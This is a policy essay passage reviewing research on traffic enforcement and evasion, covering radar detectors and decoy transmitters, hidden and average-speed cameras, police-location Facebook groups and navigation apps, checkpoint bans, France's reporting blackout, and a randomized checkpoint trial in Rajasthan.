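By 1987 Connecticut, Virginia, the District of Columbia and six Canadian provinces had banned the sale, possession or use of detectors. That year Ciccone, Goodson and Pollner compared Virginia with neighbouring Maryland, where detectors were legal, in a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They measured speeds with police radar on and off, and switched the radar on suddenly to see which fast vehicles slowed down. On a Maryland interstate, detectable radar reduced the share of vehicles above 65 mph by 20% and the share above 70 mph by 44%.

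Traffic in Virginia reacted somewhat less, which suggests that the ban had some effect. But Pezoldt and Brackett report that the same proportion of speeding vehicles in both states reacted as if they had a detector. The ban may have deterred people who rarely sped but not those who used detectors most. Police officers similarly told Pezoldt and Brackett that bans reduced detector use in cars but hardly affected truckers. This evidence is weak because it rests on officers' opinions and a comparison of two states that share a lot of through traffic, and nobody had useful measurements from before and after a ban.

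Virginia is now the only US state with a ban on radar detectors, according to the motoring blog Eric Peters Autos. An engineering blog on CR4 lists most of Canada and nearly all of Australia among the places that prohibit them. Eric Peters Autos also reports that Virginia police take less trouble to conceal their radar because they assume the ban leaves few drivers with detectors. If that is right, drivers who ignore the ban get more warning than they would in a state without one.

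### Measuring before the driver can react

An officer can defeat a radar detector's early warning by keeping the radar on standby until a vehicle is close enough to measure. Sticha (2013), a state trooper, wrote in the newspaper column *Are radar detectors accurate and effective?* that the speed reading arrives at about the same time as the detector's alarm. That is too late for a driver alone on the road, but in traffic a detector can still help because the burst that measures the first car also reaches detectors in the cars behind.

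Police laser guns reduce this spillover because little of their beam reaches anyone but the targeted driver. The officer aims a narrow beam of infrared light at one vehicle, and the gun times the reflection (Autoblog, 2010). Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of light, gives the distance, and the change in distance from one pulse to the next gives the speed. A gun can take 1,000 samples a second, so a car doing 70 mph moves about three centimetres between samples.

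Some ways of measuring speed transmit no signal, so a radar detector can't pick them up. Police can follow a car and match its speed, or time it between two marks on the road.

These methods take more work than leaving a radar running, because an officer has to pick out each vehicle. They also lose the one benefit of a detectable beam, which is that it slows every driver with a detector for about a mile. Other drivers learn of a laser check only if they see the officer pull someone over or hear of it through a phone app where drivers report police.

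### Decoy signals

A radar detector is useful to a speeding driver only if an alarm usually means police are nearby and silence usually means they aren't. Police can make silence unreliable by using radar only in brief bursts. Authorities can also make alarms unreliable by putting out transmitters that set off detectors when no officer is present.

Drivers could take a long time to start ignoring a detector whose alarms are mostly false, because slowing down takes so little time. A driver who slows from 75 to 55 mph for a mile loses about 17 seconds, worth 15 cents to someone who values time at $30 an hour. If ignoring a real radar means a $200 fine, slowing down is worthwhile as long as at least one alarm in about 1,400 is real.

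Pezoldt and Brackett tried this on ten miles of rural Texas road with 18 home-made transmitters, each small enough to hide in the grass. The next day, trucks averaged 58.2 mph where they could receive the signal and 61.1 mph where they could not. The share of trucks above 60 mph was 27% within range and 45% outside it. Cars showed no statistically significant difference. When the researchers returned two days later for a second survey, someone had removed all 18 transmitters, including several that were hard to see and reach. The researchers presumed that detector users were responsible.

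Kentucky ran a much larger trial on Interstate 75 south of Cincinnati, where a steep, curved section had an unusually high crash rate. The state installed five unmanned radars in 1986 but had to switch them off after about three months because federal regulators ruled them illegal. Congress then exempted that stretch of road so that researchers could study the idea. Pigman, Agent and colleagues switched a larger set of radars on and off over several months and recorded the speeds of more than four million vehicles (*Evaluation of Unmanned Radar Installations*, 1987).

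At Florence, where the limit was 55 mph, about 900 fewer vehicles a day exceeded 70 mph when the radars were on. The average speed in the fastest lane fell from 66.4 to 64.5 mph. At Fort Wright, a busier site where the limit was 50 mph for cars, about 350 fewer vehicles a day exceeded 65 mph, but average speeds did not change significantly.

The researchers also noted from the roadside which vehicles had visible detectors. Vehicles with detectors slowed down when the radars were on, and the others did not. Only 42% of trucks and 11% of cars had one, so the decoys reached a minority of drivers, though these were drivers the police particularly wanted to slow down. Crashes also fell, but the radars may not have been the cause, because the state had started sending trucks that were just passing through along another route in July 1986.

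False alarms can be dangerous. *Effect of Radar Transmissions on Traffic Operations at Highway Work Zones* (Ullman, 1991) tested decoy signals near roadworks. The signals had only a small effect on average speeds, and there were signs that severe braking became more common. None of these trials lasted long enough to show whether drivers eventually learn to ignore particular decoys, which would be easier if drivers shared the decoys' locations.

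A parked police car can also serve as a decoy. Pigman and colleagues cite research in which one slowed nearby traffic. Some roadside camera housings contain no camera, and *The Effectiveness of Average Speed Cameras in Great Britain* (Owen, Ursachi and Allsop, 2016) calls these dummies.

### Hidden cameras and warning signs

A fixed speed camera photographs speeding vehicles at a single spot, and local drivers soon learn where it is. Many brake just before it and speed up just after, which the European Commission (2018) calls the kangaroo effect. Authorities can respond by hiding cameras or moving them. In 2012, Montgomery County, Maryland, began moving its cameras along stretches of road, so that drivers might know which road had a camera but not exactly where. Police can also move checkpoints at random, as they did in an experiment in Rajasthan.

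*Use of marked vs unmarked road policing vehicles* (Global Road Safety Partnership, 2026) reviews research on visible and hidden enforcement. Visible enforcement works well near the site, where several studies found that it reduced speeding at least as much as hidden enforcement. Hidden enforcement has more effect on speeding and crashes over a wider area. The review concludes that a mixture probably works best.

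New Zealand tested this directly. Police there could use speed cameras only in signed areas, mostly stretches with a record of speed-related crashes, and the cameras were generally easy to see. From mid-1997, police in one of the country's four regions hid their cameras on roads with a 100 km/h limit and publicised the change. Drivers in that region still knew which areas might have a camera, but could no longer spot it and brake. Keall, Povey and Frith (2002) compared the region with the rest of the country and found that speeds, crashes and casualties fell in the signed areas. They also fell on 100 km/h roads in general, which braking at known cameras could not have produced.

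Only one region used hidden cameras, so something else about that region could have caused part of the difference. The trial also could not separate the effect of hiding the cameras from the effect of telling the public about them. Hidden cameras may also work partly by catching more people. A 2003 analysis, summarised in the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Speed Limit Enforcement*, estimated that average speeds on open roads fell by 0.8% for every 10,000 extra speeding tickets. Public attitudes changed at first but later largely returned to their pre-trial state.

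More recently, New Zealand has put signs at all its fixed cameras, and it also operates mobile cameras from SUVs that can turn up anywhere. According to AutoTrader's *NZTA now controls the speed camera network*, the share of drivers obeying the limit at ten new camera sites rose from 57% to 98%. That is an impressive local effect, but the figure doesn't measure whether drivers still obey the limit a mile further on.

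In Australia, New South Wales made a similar change with much less public support. Until 2020, its mobile camera operators put warning signs on the road around the camera car. The state government then removed the signs, made the cars less conspicuous and began fining people who were less than 10 km/h over the limit. The NRMA, a motorists' organisation, reported that mobile cameras led to 22,000 fines in June 2021, up from 2,300 in June 2020.

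The tenfold increase could have occurred without people driving faster. Drivers no longer had signs to prompt them to brake, and the lower threshold allowed fines for speeds that had not triggered them before. The government also increased camera operation from 7,000 to 21,000 hours a month. The NRMA later reported that the number of fines had stayed steady during this expansion. If so, fines per hour fell by about two-thirds, possibly because drivers had begun to slow down everywhere or because the extra hours were at quieter or slower sites.

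The government had cited research predicting that removing the signs would save 34 to 43 lives a year. According to CarAdvice's *Warning signs return to mobile speed cameras in NSW after public backlash*, road deaths did not fall during the experiment. The state had 353 road deaths in 2019 and 284 in 2020, according to Transport for NSW, its transport department. The lack of a fall is weaker evidence against hidden cameras than it seems, because chance could easily hide a real saving of the predicted size. With around 300 deaths a year, chance alone gives the difference between two years' totals a standard deviation of about 25. The pandemic also changed how much people drove. In its review, the department did not estimate how many injuries or deaths the mobile cameras had prevented, and left that to a later evaluation.

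Drivers complained, and the signs became an election issue. CarAdvice's *Warning signs for mobile speed cameras return to NSW* reports that they started to return in January 2023. A new government finished restoring them that April. Fines then fell by 88%, from more than 55,000 in part of 2022 to 6,650 in the same part of 2023, according to the motoring site CarExplore. The roads minister welcomed the result as common sense in the NSW Government's *Fines plummet on return of warning signs for mobile speed cameras*.

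But we would expect fines to fall whether drivers slowed down for the whole journey or only for the few hundred metres around the sign. The American detector studies found the second pattern. To tell which happened in New South Wales, someone would have to measure speeds at random points away from the cameras, before and after each change.

### Average-speed cameras

Knowing where an average-speed camera is doesn't help a driver who wants to save time, so authorities don't need to hide it. Two cameras a measured distance apart each read the number plate of every passing vehicle and record the time. A computer then divides the distance by the time between readings to get the vehicle's average speed. In Britain the measured stretches range from 390 metres to 46 kilometres.

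On a six-mile road with a 60 mph limit and one ordinary camera, a driver who prefers 75 can brake to 60 for the 0.2 miles around the camera and do 75 for the other 5.8 miles. The camera records a legal 60 mph. But the whole trip takes 290 seconds, an average of 74.4 mph, and a pair of cameras at the two ends would record that average.

Braking at the second camera would not help much either. After 5.8 miles at 75 mph, the driver would have to drive the last 0.2 miles at about 9 mph to bring the average down to 60. Any legal trip takes at least six minutes, the time it takes at the limit, so speeding on part of the stretch saves no time. Saving time is a large part of the reason to speed, so the cameras reduce b in the deterrence condition as well as raising p.

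Drivers can still get around the system. They can leave the road before the second camera, which is why Owen and colleagues advise against using the system where there are many exits. A driver who stops for coffee between cameras can speed before and after the break. Drivers can also take a different road or speed up after the last camera.

By 2013 several evaluations had reported high compliance and fewer serious crashes on roads with average-speed cameras. But a review that year by Soole and colleagues criticized their methods. None of the evaluations it covered had used comparison sites, few had accounted for other possible causes, and most had not tested for statistical significance. Camera manufacturers or the authorities running the cameras had carried out much of the work.

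Owen and colleagues tried to improve on this in a study for the RAC Foundation, a British motoring research charity. They found 51 permanent sites installed between 2000 and 2015 and analysed 25 of them, covering 294 km. They excluded sites where there had already been other speed cameras or a change of speed limit. In a simple before-and-after comparison of a smaller set of sites, fatal and serious collisions fell by half, from 146 in the three years before installation to 73 in the three years after.

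Much of that fall could have happened without cameras. Collisions were becoming less common across the country, and authorities tend to choose sites that have just had a few bad years. An unusually bad period is likely to be followed by a more normal one even without any intervention, which is called regression to the mean. The researchers used monthly records going back to 1990, allowed for the trend on 13,160 km of similar roads nearby, and excluded the period that had led each authority to choose its site. Fatal and serious collisions were 25% more frequent during those periods than in the other months before the cameras were installed.

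With these adjustments, fatal and serious collisions fell by 36.4% (95% confidence interval 25% to 46%), and injury collisions of all kinds fell by 16% (9% to 22%). At a few sites that authorities had considered for cameras but could not afford to equip, collisions fell by only 3% relative to similar roads, which could easily have been chance.

In a letter to a transport magazine headed *Report overplays the benefits of average speed cameras*, Francis (2016) dismissed the estimates as a repeat of "similarly absurd claims" for ordinary cameras. The sites without average speed cameras partly answer this objection, because authorities had also picked them for their collision records, yet their collisions barely fell. But there were only six or seven of these sites, and the researchers had to estimate the selection period for 11 of the 25 camera sites. They acknowledge that some regression to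 the mean may remain in their figures. They also did not check whether fast drivers moved to other roads, where any extra crashes would be outside the camera sites.

These figures compare average-speed cameras with no cameras. *Safety Impact of Average Speed Control in the UK* (Lahrmann and colleagues, 2016) studied places where authorities had replaced fixed cameras with an average-speed system. The CMF Clearinghouse, a database of road safety measures, lists the study's estimate as 70% fewer crashes in its entry *Install automated section speed enforcement system*. The standard error of 11 percentage points implies a range from roughly 48% to 92%. An additional benefit this large deserves some suspicion, since a few unusual sites could account for it, but we would expect some improvement because braking briefly at a camera does little to lower a driver's average speed.

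### Cost, privacy and fairness

Cost held back average-speed cameras for years. Owen and colleagues put the price of a permanent system at up to £1.5 million per mile in 2000, but only about £100,000 per mile by 2016. Their collision figures allow a rough estimate of the cost per collision avoided. There were 73 fatal or serious collisions in three years on 117 km of road with cameras. If the cameras reduced collisions by 36.4%, there would have been about 115 without them. The cameras would therefore have prevented about 0.19 collisions per mile per year, or nearly two per mile over ten years. Over that period, installation at the 2016 price would cost around £50,000 for each fatal or serious collision avoided, excluding running costs. At the highest price in 2000, it would have cost nearly £800,000.

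Privacy is a stronger objection to average-speed cameras than to ordinary ones. An ordinary camera needs to photograph only speeding vehicles, but an average-speed system has to record every number plate because it can't calculate a vehicle's average speed until the vehicle reaches the second camera. The records show where and when law-abiding people drove. An operator can argue that the system needs those records for only a few minutes and can delete them as soon as a vehicle passes the second camera within the limit. This answers the objection only if the operator does delete them, which drivers can't check for themselves.

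People object to hidden cameras mainly because the cameras seem designed to raise money. In New South Wales, $47 million of the $75 million collected in speeding fines in one financial year came from drivers who were slightly over the limit, according to the NRMA. The state's premier, Chris Minns, said in the NSW Government's *NSW mobile speed camera program now most transparent in Australia* that it was better for people to slow down at once than to get a fine in the post two weeks later.

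The delay is a weakness. The Global Road Safety Partnership cites a study that compared visible and hidden enforcement, with immediate or delayed penalties, and found that hidden enforcement reduced speeding most when police stopped the driver immediately. That favours unmarked patrol cars over hidden cameras, although patrol cars need officers. But the case for hiding mobile cameras doesn't depend on revenue. As the NRMA itself explains, signed fixed cameras are meant to slow people at known danger spots, whereas mobile cameras are meant to affect speeds across the whole network. A sign in front of a mobile camera shows drivers exactly where they need to comply.

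Average-speed cameras avoid much of this argument because they stand on tall poles where everyone can see them, and a brief lapse is less likely to bring a fine. A driver who does 70 mph for one mile and 58 for the other five on the six-mile road above averages just under 60 and gets no fine, while an ordinary camera on the faster mile would have recorded 70. In May 2025, two years after it brought back its warning signs, New South Wales began a trial of average-speed cameras for all vehicles, with a two-month warning period before the first fines.

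## Police-location groups and checkpoint-warning apps

A warning about an alcohol or drug check can do more harm than a warning about a speed trap. A speeding driver who is warned in time can obey the law by braking, but a driver who has been drinking can't sober up before reaching a breath test. That driver can give up the trip, wait until the police leave, or take another road, and the last two may still put an unfit driver on the road.

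People now share many of these warnings through Facebook groups and pages. In Queensland, Australia, members post the locations of speed cameras, phone-detection cameras, random breath tests and roadside drug tests. Researchers at the University of the Sunshine Coast have done five studies of how these warnings relate to driving after taking drugs.

### Who uses the groups

*Police location pages and groups on Facebook* (Mills, Truelove and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 890 Queensland drivers who had taken cannabis, MDMA or methamphetamine in the previous year. Of these, 219 used police-location groups, 94 of them to avoid roadside drug tests. Those 94 reported an average of 75 drug-driving trips in the past year, compared with 31 for the other 125 members. The 94 also looked at the posts more often, a few times a week instead of a few times a month, and trusted them more.

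Frequent offenders have the most reason to look up police locations, just as fast drivers have the most reason to buy radar detectors, so these figures don't show that the groups encourage drug driving. The 94 also scored higher on a measure of disordered drug use, which is consistent with frequent offenders seeking out the groups.

The researchers recruited people through Facebook, so the sample probably overstates how many drug users belong to such groups. In The Conversation's *Police location sites on Facebook are helping drivers avoid detection*, they wrote that group members did not drug-drive more than non-members. But their counts suggest a small difference, with 142 of the 219 members (65%) and, by subtraction, 379 of the 671 non-members (56%) reporting at least one drug-driving trip in the past year. The researchers may have been comparing how often people drug-drove.

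Both members and non-members thought police were unlikely to catch them. This limits how much the groups can weaken deterrence, because a driver who already ignores a small risk will hardly behave differently if the risk halves.

*Facebook and drug driving* (Mills, Truelove and Freeman, 2023) examined posts and comments in two of the groups and on three pages. Between February and April 2021, it found 282 posts about drug-testing operations (about three a day) and 1,823 comments on them. Some commenters described drug-driving without being punished. Others did not know how long to wait after taking a drug, said the tests were meant to raise money, or reported changing how they drove when they saw an operation. The study does not show how common these views are among the many members who never comment.

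Thirty members then explained their reasons in interviews for *Finding the Police Before the Police Find Them* (Mills, Freeman and Truelove, 2024). All used illegal drugs, medical cannabis or both. They wanted to avoid a charge, which they thought would damage their lives, and many considered the law unfair. When they saw a post about a drug test, they delayed driving or took another route. Fear of the penalty led these drivers to use the groups because that was easier than not driving.

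### Back roads and delays

*Is drug driving more common among those who know where the police are* (Mills and Truelove, 2024) reports a second survey, which measured both responses among 640 Queensland drivers who had taken cannabis, methamphetamine, MDMA or cocaine in the previous 30 days. About a third, 215 people, used the groups to find out where drug tests were. After seeing a relevant post, they reported deciding to take a back road 946 times (an average of 4.4 per member) and to delay driving 473 times (2.2 per member).

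A detour by a driver with drugs in their system is a clear failure for the police, because the trip still takes place and the driver isn't tested. A delay is harder to judge. A driver who waits until the drug has worn off has made the road safer, partly because of the warning, while one who waits an hour until the police pack up has only avoided a charge. The count of 473 doesn't separate these two kinds of delay.

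The two-to-one ratio is based on decisions rather than people, so a few members who drive every day could have supplied most of the detours. It also leaves out cases where a member checks the posts, sees nothing nearby and sets off, which may be the groups' most important effect. Nobody knows how many of the 946 detours avoided an actual test, because without the detour some drivers might have passed the site after the police had left, or passed it without being stopped.

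People who used the groups to find drug-test locations were more worried about being caught than non-users, knew more about the penalties and procedures, and were more likely to know others who used the groups in the same way. If the posts mainly reassured people, we would expect users to be less worried. Worried drivers may be more likely to join, or a steady stream of posts may convince members that police are everywhere. We can't tell which from a survey that questioned people only once.

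### Why escapes matter

The most recent survey, *Understanding roadside drug testing (RDT) in a digital age* (Anderson, Schoots and Truelove, 2026), examined what distinguishes drug users who drive after taking drugs from those who don't. It recruited 796 licensed Queensland drivers through social media, aiming for people with a history of illegal drug use. About 95% knew that police carry out roadside drug tests, but knowing this was unrelated to how likely they thought they were to be caught. Among the drug users, the two strongest predictors of drug driving were how likely they thought police were to catch them and whether they had already done it without being punished.

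Stafford and Warr called getting away with an offence "punishment avoidance", and a warning network makes it more common. Suppose a person makes 75 drug-driving trips a year, the average among the 94 in the first survey, and has a 1% chance of being caught on each trip. Their chance of getting through the year without being caught is 47%. If a group helps them avoid half of the encounters in which police would catch them, that chance rises to 69%. Many more members then start the next year having got away with it, and they may go on offending even on nights when they don't check the group.

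An earlier study, *Deterrence of Drug Driving*, found something similar when the Australian Capital Territory introduced roadside saliva tests. People who had avoided being caught, or knew others who had, were more likely to say they would drug-drive in future. Their views on the certainty, severity and speed of punishment did not predict this, so the two studies differ on the importance of perceived certainty.

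Part of the link is true by definition, though. A person has to drug-drive to get away with it, so frequent offenders will have had more escapes whether or not escapes encourage anyone. Anderson and colleagues also questioned each driver only once, so they could not see whether an escape came before an increase in offending. They found that people with a lower opinion of the police used technology more to avoid police, but this opinion did not predict drug driving once the researchers accounted for perceived risk and past escapes.

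None of the Queensland studies estimates how much drug driving the groups cause. The surveys used volunteers who described their own offences from memory, and no study had a comparison group that lost or gained access to the warnings. A convincing estimate would need a change in access that was unrelated to the drivers themselves. For example, if Facebook closed the groups in some districts a few months before others, researchers could compare the districts' crash records and roadside test results.

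### The dispute over apps

Phone apps offer the same service to people who don't belong to a group. In March 2011, four US senators asked Apple, Google and the maker of BlackBerry phones to remove apps that showed drunk-driving checkpoints. BlackBerry's maker agreed, and Apple later stopped accepting apps that showed checkpoints the police had not published.

New York's police department revived the argument in 2019 with a letter to Google about Waze, its navigation app. Waze users can report where they see police, and the reports appear on other users' maps. According to Android Authority's *NYPD to Google* (2019), the department wrote that posting checkpoint locations "only serves to aid impaired and intoxicated drivers to evade checkpoints" and might be a crime.

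Google replied that telling drivers about speed traps lets them be more careful and make safer decisions. Waze had long argued that people drive more carefully when they think police are near. The American studies of radar detectors found that this is true of speed, at least for a mile or so. But the police had complained about drunk drivers, who are still impaired after they see an alert. Google's argument would apply to drunk driving only if knowing that police are out persuaded people not to drive after drinking.

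### Checkpoints that police announce themselves

There is good evidence that it can, because many American police departments announce when and where they will hold checkpoints. The police want drivers to hear about these checkpoints because they are meant to deter more people than they catch.

In *Motor Vehicle Injury Alcohol-Impaired Driving*, the Community Preventive Services Task Force, a US panel of public health experts, reviewed studies of checkpoint programmes with publicity campaigns. Across ten American studies, deaths in crashes thought to involve alcohol fell by a median of 8.9%, with the middle half of the estimates between 3.5% and 16.5%. Most of these programmes lasted one to three years, and the Task Force warns that its results may not apply to a few checkpoints held over a short period.

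Publicity without much enforcement seems to do little. *MV PICCS Intervention*, a summary by the US public health agency CDC, cites an evaluation of publicised enforcement campaigns in seven states. The states with more enforcement and more publicity had fewer deaths than their neighbours, while deaths did not fall in those with less of both. Because enforcement and publicity varied together, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

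Around a dozen US states have banned checkpoints, mostly through state supreme court rulings, which makes it possible to test the effect of removing them. The cases typically took three or four years, so the date of a ban had little to do with recent trends in drunk driving. Matsuzawa (2025), in *Essays In Health Economics & Economics of Crime*, compared states before and after a ban with states that had none. In the first five years after a ban, deaths in crashes involving a driver who had been drinking rose by 12.4%. The increase was larger in populous counties, where checkpoints are more common, and there was no increase during weekday working hours, when few people drive drunk. The estimates for later years are too imprecise to show whether the effect lasted.

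Arrests for drunk driving also rose after the bans, by 12% to 17%. If checkpoints had worked mainly by taking drunk drivers off the road, we would expect fewer arrests without them. The rise suggests that more people were driving drunk, and a smaller set of survey data also points to an increase. But some of the extra arrests could have come from police who no longer had to staff checkpoints and could patrol more for swerving cars, which may be a better way to catch drunk drivers.

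So announced checkpoints can deter drunk driving, and Waze's reply is at least partly right. But someone who reads on Thursday about weekend checkpoints can arrange a lift before they start drinking, while a Waze alert at midnight can reach someone who is already drunk and wants to get home. Also, most of the bans date from the late 1980s and 1990s, before drivers had live maps, and Matsuzawa acknowledges that better communication could have changed the effect of checkpoints since then.

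Two later studies that CDC cites are more useful on this point. In Los Angeles between 2013 and 2017, crashes involving alcohol fell for about a week after a checkpoint. In Brisbane, Queensland, between 2012 and 2018, crashes also fell in the week after a breath-testing operation. Police-location groups were multiplying on Facebook during much of that time, so the groups can't have cancelled the effect completely. Nobody has measured whether the effect would have been larger without them.

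A live warning may also do little to weaken an effect that lasts a week. Members who read about tonight's checkpoint don't learn where the police will be later in the week, but they are reminded that police are testing drivers in the area.

### Testing everyone, and testing often

American officers can ask for a breath test at a checkpoint only if they suspect the driver has been drinking. In Australia and several European countries, police can test every driver they stop, which is called random breath testing. Drunk drivers are more likely to be caught at these stops because they can't get through by speaking clearly and looking calm. The Task Force found one recent evaluation of this system, from New Zealand, where serious and fatal crashes at night fell by 22.1%. That is more than double the American median, but it comes from a single programme and measures a different kind of crash.

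The number of tests matters as much as the method. According to RNZ's *Detection is not prevention*, New Zealand police expect to carry out about 50,000 roadside drug tests a year, compared with more than four million breath tests. If a warning network reveals half the breath-testing sites, drivers can still run into many others. Drug tests are far rarer, so each post about a drug-testing site removes a much larger share of the risk of being tested.

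The Australian Institute of Criminology's *Findings from the DUMA program* makes a related argument about roadside drug testing. To deter drivers, police probably have to keep testing at a high level, and there may be a tipping point at which drivers' experiences of being detected start to outweigh their experiences of avoiding detection. Nobody knows where that point is, but a warning network would raise it.

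### When a warning helps and when it harms

The deterrence condition from the first section can show when an alert leads a drunk person to drive and when it deters them. Suppose a person who has been drinking would pay b to drive home instead of taking a taxi. Without an alert, the expected penalty is pF, so the person drives if b > pF. Now suppose an app shows a checkpoint on the usual route. Driving into it would mean almost certain arrest, but a clear back road would add only time and trouble that the person would pay c to avoid. The person now drives if b > c.

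The alert therefore causes a drunk trip when c < b < pF, and prevents one when pF < b < c. If an arrest costs the driver $5,000 and the usual risk is one in 100, pF is $50. Suppose the back road costs $5. Someone who values the drive at $30 would take a taxi without the app, but takes the back road with it. If the checkpoint is on the only bridge home, there is no back road, so someone who values the drive at $80 and would have risked it without the app now takes a taxi.

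The Queensland members chose detours twice as often as delays, which suggests that taking a back road was usually easy. Police can change this by choosing places that are hard to go around or by covering several routes at once.

But the app also affects people on nights when it shows no checkpoints. A driver who trusts an empty map will think the risk is well below one in 100, and both people in the example may then drive. If there are many checkpoints, the map is seldom empty. If police also run some checkpoints that nobody has time to report, drivers can no longer safely trust an empty map. If there are few checkpoints and most of them appear on the app, the app mostly helps people avoid arrest.

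Harrison Schramm, an operations researcher, took a more relaxed view in INFORMS's *Police vs. smartphone DUI apps* (2011). He pointed out that police can download the same app. Suppose drivers have two roads home and the police have one checkpoint. If the app shows it on the first road, the police can move it to the second, where drivers who believe the app will go. Drivers can anticipate this and take the first road. The best plan for both sides is to choose at random, which gives the driver a 50% chance of being caught, the same as if the app did not exist. With n roads the chance is 1/n.

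This only works if the police can move as quickly as the reports arrive. Suppose they choose one of the two roads at random, and the first report appears after ten minutes. If they stay for four hours, drivers lack the information for ten minutes in 240, and their average chance of being caught is about 2%. If the police choose a road again every half hour, the chance is about 17%. They would have to choose again every ten minutes to raise it to 50%, and a team that has to set out cones and signs each time would get little testing done.

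### Smaller, moving and pretend checkpoints

Police in Jefferson County, Missouri, noticed fewer cars and fewer arrests at their checkpoints once drivers could share locations on Facebook and Twitter. MediaPost's *Social Media Transforms Sobriety Checkpoints* reports that the police switched to a larger number of small operations that moved more often and used minor roads. The drop in traffic suggests that drivers were avoiding the old sites. The drop in arrests is more ambiguous, since it could also mean that fewer people were driving drunk.

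French police seem to have made a similar change. Alcohol and drug checks there used to stay in one place for several hours, but Caradisiac's *Contrôles routiers* (2026), a French motoring magazine article, says navigation apps have ended this.

Small checkpoints can be as effective as large ones. NHTSA, the federal road safety agency, estimates that a typical American checkpoint with 15 or more officers costs $5,000 to $7,000. But teams of three to five can also run checkpoints, and two rural counties in West Virginia did so weekly for a year. In the Brisbane study, crashes fell after both small and large operations. Fifteen officers split into three teams can cover three roads instead of one, which leaves drivers fewer ways around. An experiment in Rajasthan compared moving checkpoints with fixed ones.

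A phantom checkpoint is even cheaper. One or two officers put out signs and park a patrol car with flashing lights, perhaps next to a breath-testing van, but don't stop anyone. Lacey, Wiliszowski and colleagues (2017), in *Determining the Effectiveness of Flexible Checkpoints*, tested the idea with the Illinois State Police. In 2009, police held real checkpoints every month in two counties and added phantom ones in one, Madison County. The researchers compared single-vehicle crashes at night, which often involve alcohol, and questioned people at driver licensing offices.

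Adding phantom checkpoints did not significantly reduce these crashes, and people in Madison County did not become more aware of checkpoints. Fewer of them reported driving after drinking than in the previous year, but the difference could have been due to chance. With one test county and one year of data, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit. The lack of change in awareness is more discouraging, since phantom checkpoints can only work if people notice them.

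Warning networks could help or hurt phantom checkpoints. If someone reports a phantom checkpoint on Waze as a real one, the warning reaches many more people than drive past it. But Lacey and colleagues stress that the public should not find out which checkpoints are phantoms, and a driver who passes one can just as easily post that the police aren't stopping anybody.

In one variant, police put phantom checkpoints on the roads leading to a real one, so that drivers who turn off to avoid a phantom end up at the real checkpoint. NHTSA (2017) lists this as one of three ways to place phantom checkpoints, but the Illinois study did not test it separately. Schramm similarly suggested that police could post false reports on the apps. Truckers slowed down for decoy radar transmitters, but a drunk driver who heeds a false report may just take another back road.

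### France's blackout on reports

France has tried to stop the warnings without changing the checkpoints. Under a law of December 2019 and a decree of April 2021, police can ask for a temporary ban on showing certain checks in navigation apps. According to the French government's *Le signalement de certains contrôles routiers particulièrement sensibles pourra être interdit* (2021), the prefect, who represents the state locally, can impose a ban of up to two hours for alcohol and drug checks. The interior minister can impose one of up to 12 hours for operations linked to terrorism or a kidnapping. The ban can cover the area within two kilometres of the check in a town and within ten kilometres elsewhere.

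Drivers can still report police locations without penalty, but the app must not pass the reports on. An operator that passes them on risks a €30,000 fine and two years in prison for those responsible. The police have to tell operators where the zone is, but a circle with a ten-kilometre radius covers 314 square kilometres, so someone who learned of the ban would still not know which road to avoid.

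The government left speed checks out of the rule because warnings about them make drivers slow down, which is what the police want. Police can also choose not to request a ban when they want drivers to know about checks, for example at the start of the holidays. The government thus accepted Waze's argument for speed checks but rejected it for drink and drug checks. Other countries have different rules. According to Politis' *Cyprus Weighs Limits on Real-Time Police Alerts After EU Court Ruling*, Switzerland bans systems that warn of speed checks, while Germany lets people install the apps but forbids drivers to use their camera warnings on the road.

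The blackout was due to start in November 2021, but that month France's constitutional court partly struck down the provisions behind it (Conseil constitutionnel, *Décision n° 2021-948 QPC du 24 novembre 2021*, 2021). When the parliamentarian Luc Geismar asked whether the technical system worked, the interior minister replied in July 2023 that it was not yet running and that developers would start building it soon (Geismar, *Système d'information aux services électroniques d'aide à la conduite*).

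In April 2024 another parliamentarian complained that Waze users had revealed a police operation in the Pyrénées-Orientales within minutes. In *Contrôles de la gendarmerie nationale entravés par Waze* (Blanc, 2024), she asked whether the authorities could jam such apps for a few hours. The operation seized 55 kg of cannabis resin, but she suggested it might have found more without the reports. Her term ended before the minister answered.

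Coyote System, a French company that makes a navigation app, had meanwhile challenged the decree in court. It argued that EU law generally leaves the regulation of an online service to the country where the service is based. In June 2026 the EU's highest court ruled that France may impose such bans on companies based in other member states only under certain conditions. Except in urgent cases, France must first notify the European Commission and ask the company's home country to act, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Information society services* (2026). These steps could be impractical for a ban that lasts two hours, unless a court accepts that roadside checks are urgent or that one notification can cover many of them.

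The judges also addressed the defence that an app merely passes on what its users write, ruling that a company controls that information and is liable for it if its algorithm decides which reports to show and in what order. Courthouse News' *France can demand porn-site age checks and limit police alerts* (2026) notes that the case now returns to the French courts, which must decide whether the decree meets the conditions.

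There appear to be no published figures on whether the blackout leads to more arrests or fewer drunk drivers. The change of tactics that Caradisiac describes suggests that, as of July 2026, French police were not relying on it. Once the blackout works, it would be easy to evaluate. Police could list the checks that qualify, request a blackout for a random half, and compare how many drivers they test and how many fail in each half. To find out whether it also deters drunk driving, they would have to randomise whole districts for several months and count crashes, because a driver who sees no warning can't know that the app has withheld one.

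## Fixed and rotating sobriety checkpoints in Rajasthan

Police in Missouri and France began moving their checkpoints more often once drivers could share locations. Accounts of those changes don't compare them with places that kept the old system, so it is hard to tell whether they reduced drunk driving. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Rajasthan in 2010 and 2011 compared fixed and rotating checkpoints. Some police stations held all their checkpoints at one site, while others rotated them at random among three. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2024) found that rotation prevented more accidents, apparently because drivers learned to avoid the fixed sites.

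### How the trial worked

Each station's police chief ranked the three best places in the area to catch drunk drivers. The researchers then assigned stations to groups at random. Stations in the fixed group held their checkpoints at the top-ranked site as far as possible, on the day of the week the chief thought best. Stations in the rotating group moved theirs among the three sites on random days, following a schedule from the researchers. The control group had no campaign.

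A pilot covered 40 police stations in September and October 2010, and the main trial covered 183 between September and November 2011, in an area with about 30 million people. Across both rounds, 75 stations had fixed checkpoints, 72 had rotating ones and 76 were controls. Treated stations in the pilot had two checkpoints a week. In the main trial, the researchers randomly assigned treated stations one, two or three a week, for two to three months.

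With two checkpoints a week, a fixed schedule puts police on the best road on 29% of nights and never on the other two. Rotation puts them on each road on about 10% of nights. A driver who always takes the best road therefore faces only a third as much risk under rotation as under a fixed schedule, but can't escape it by switching roads.

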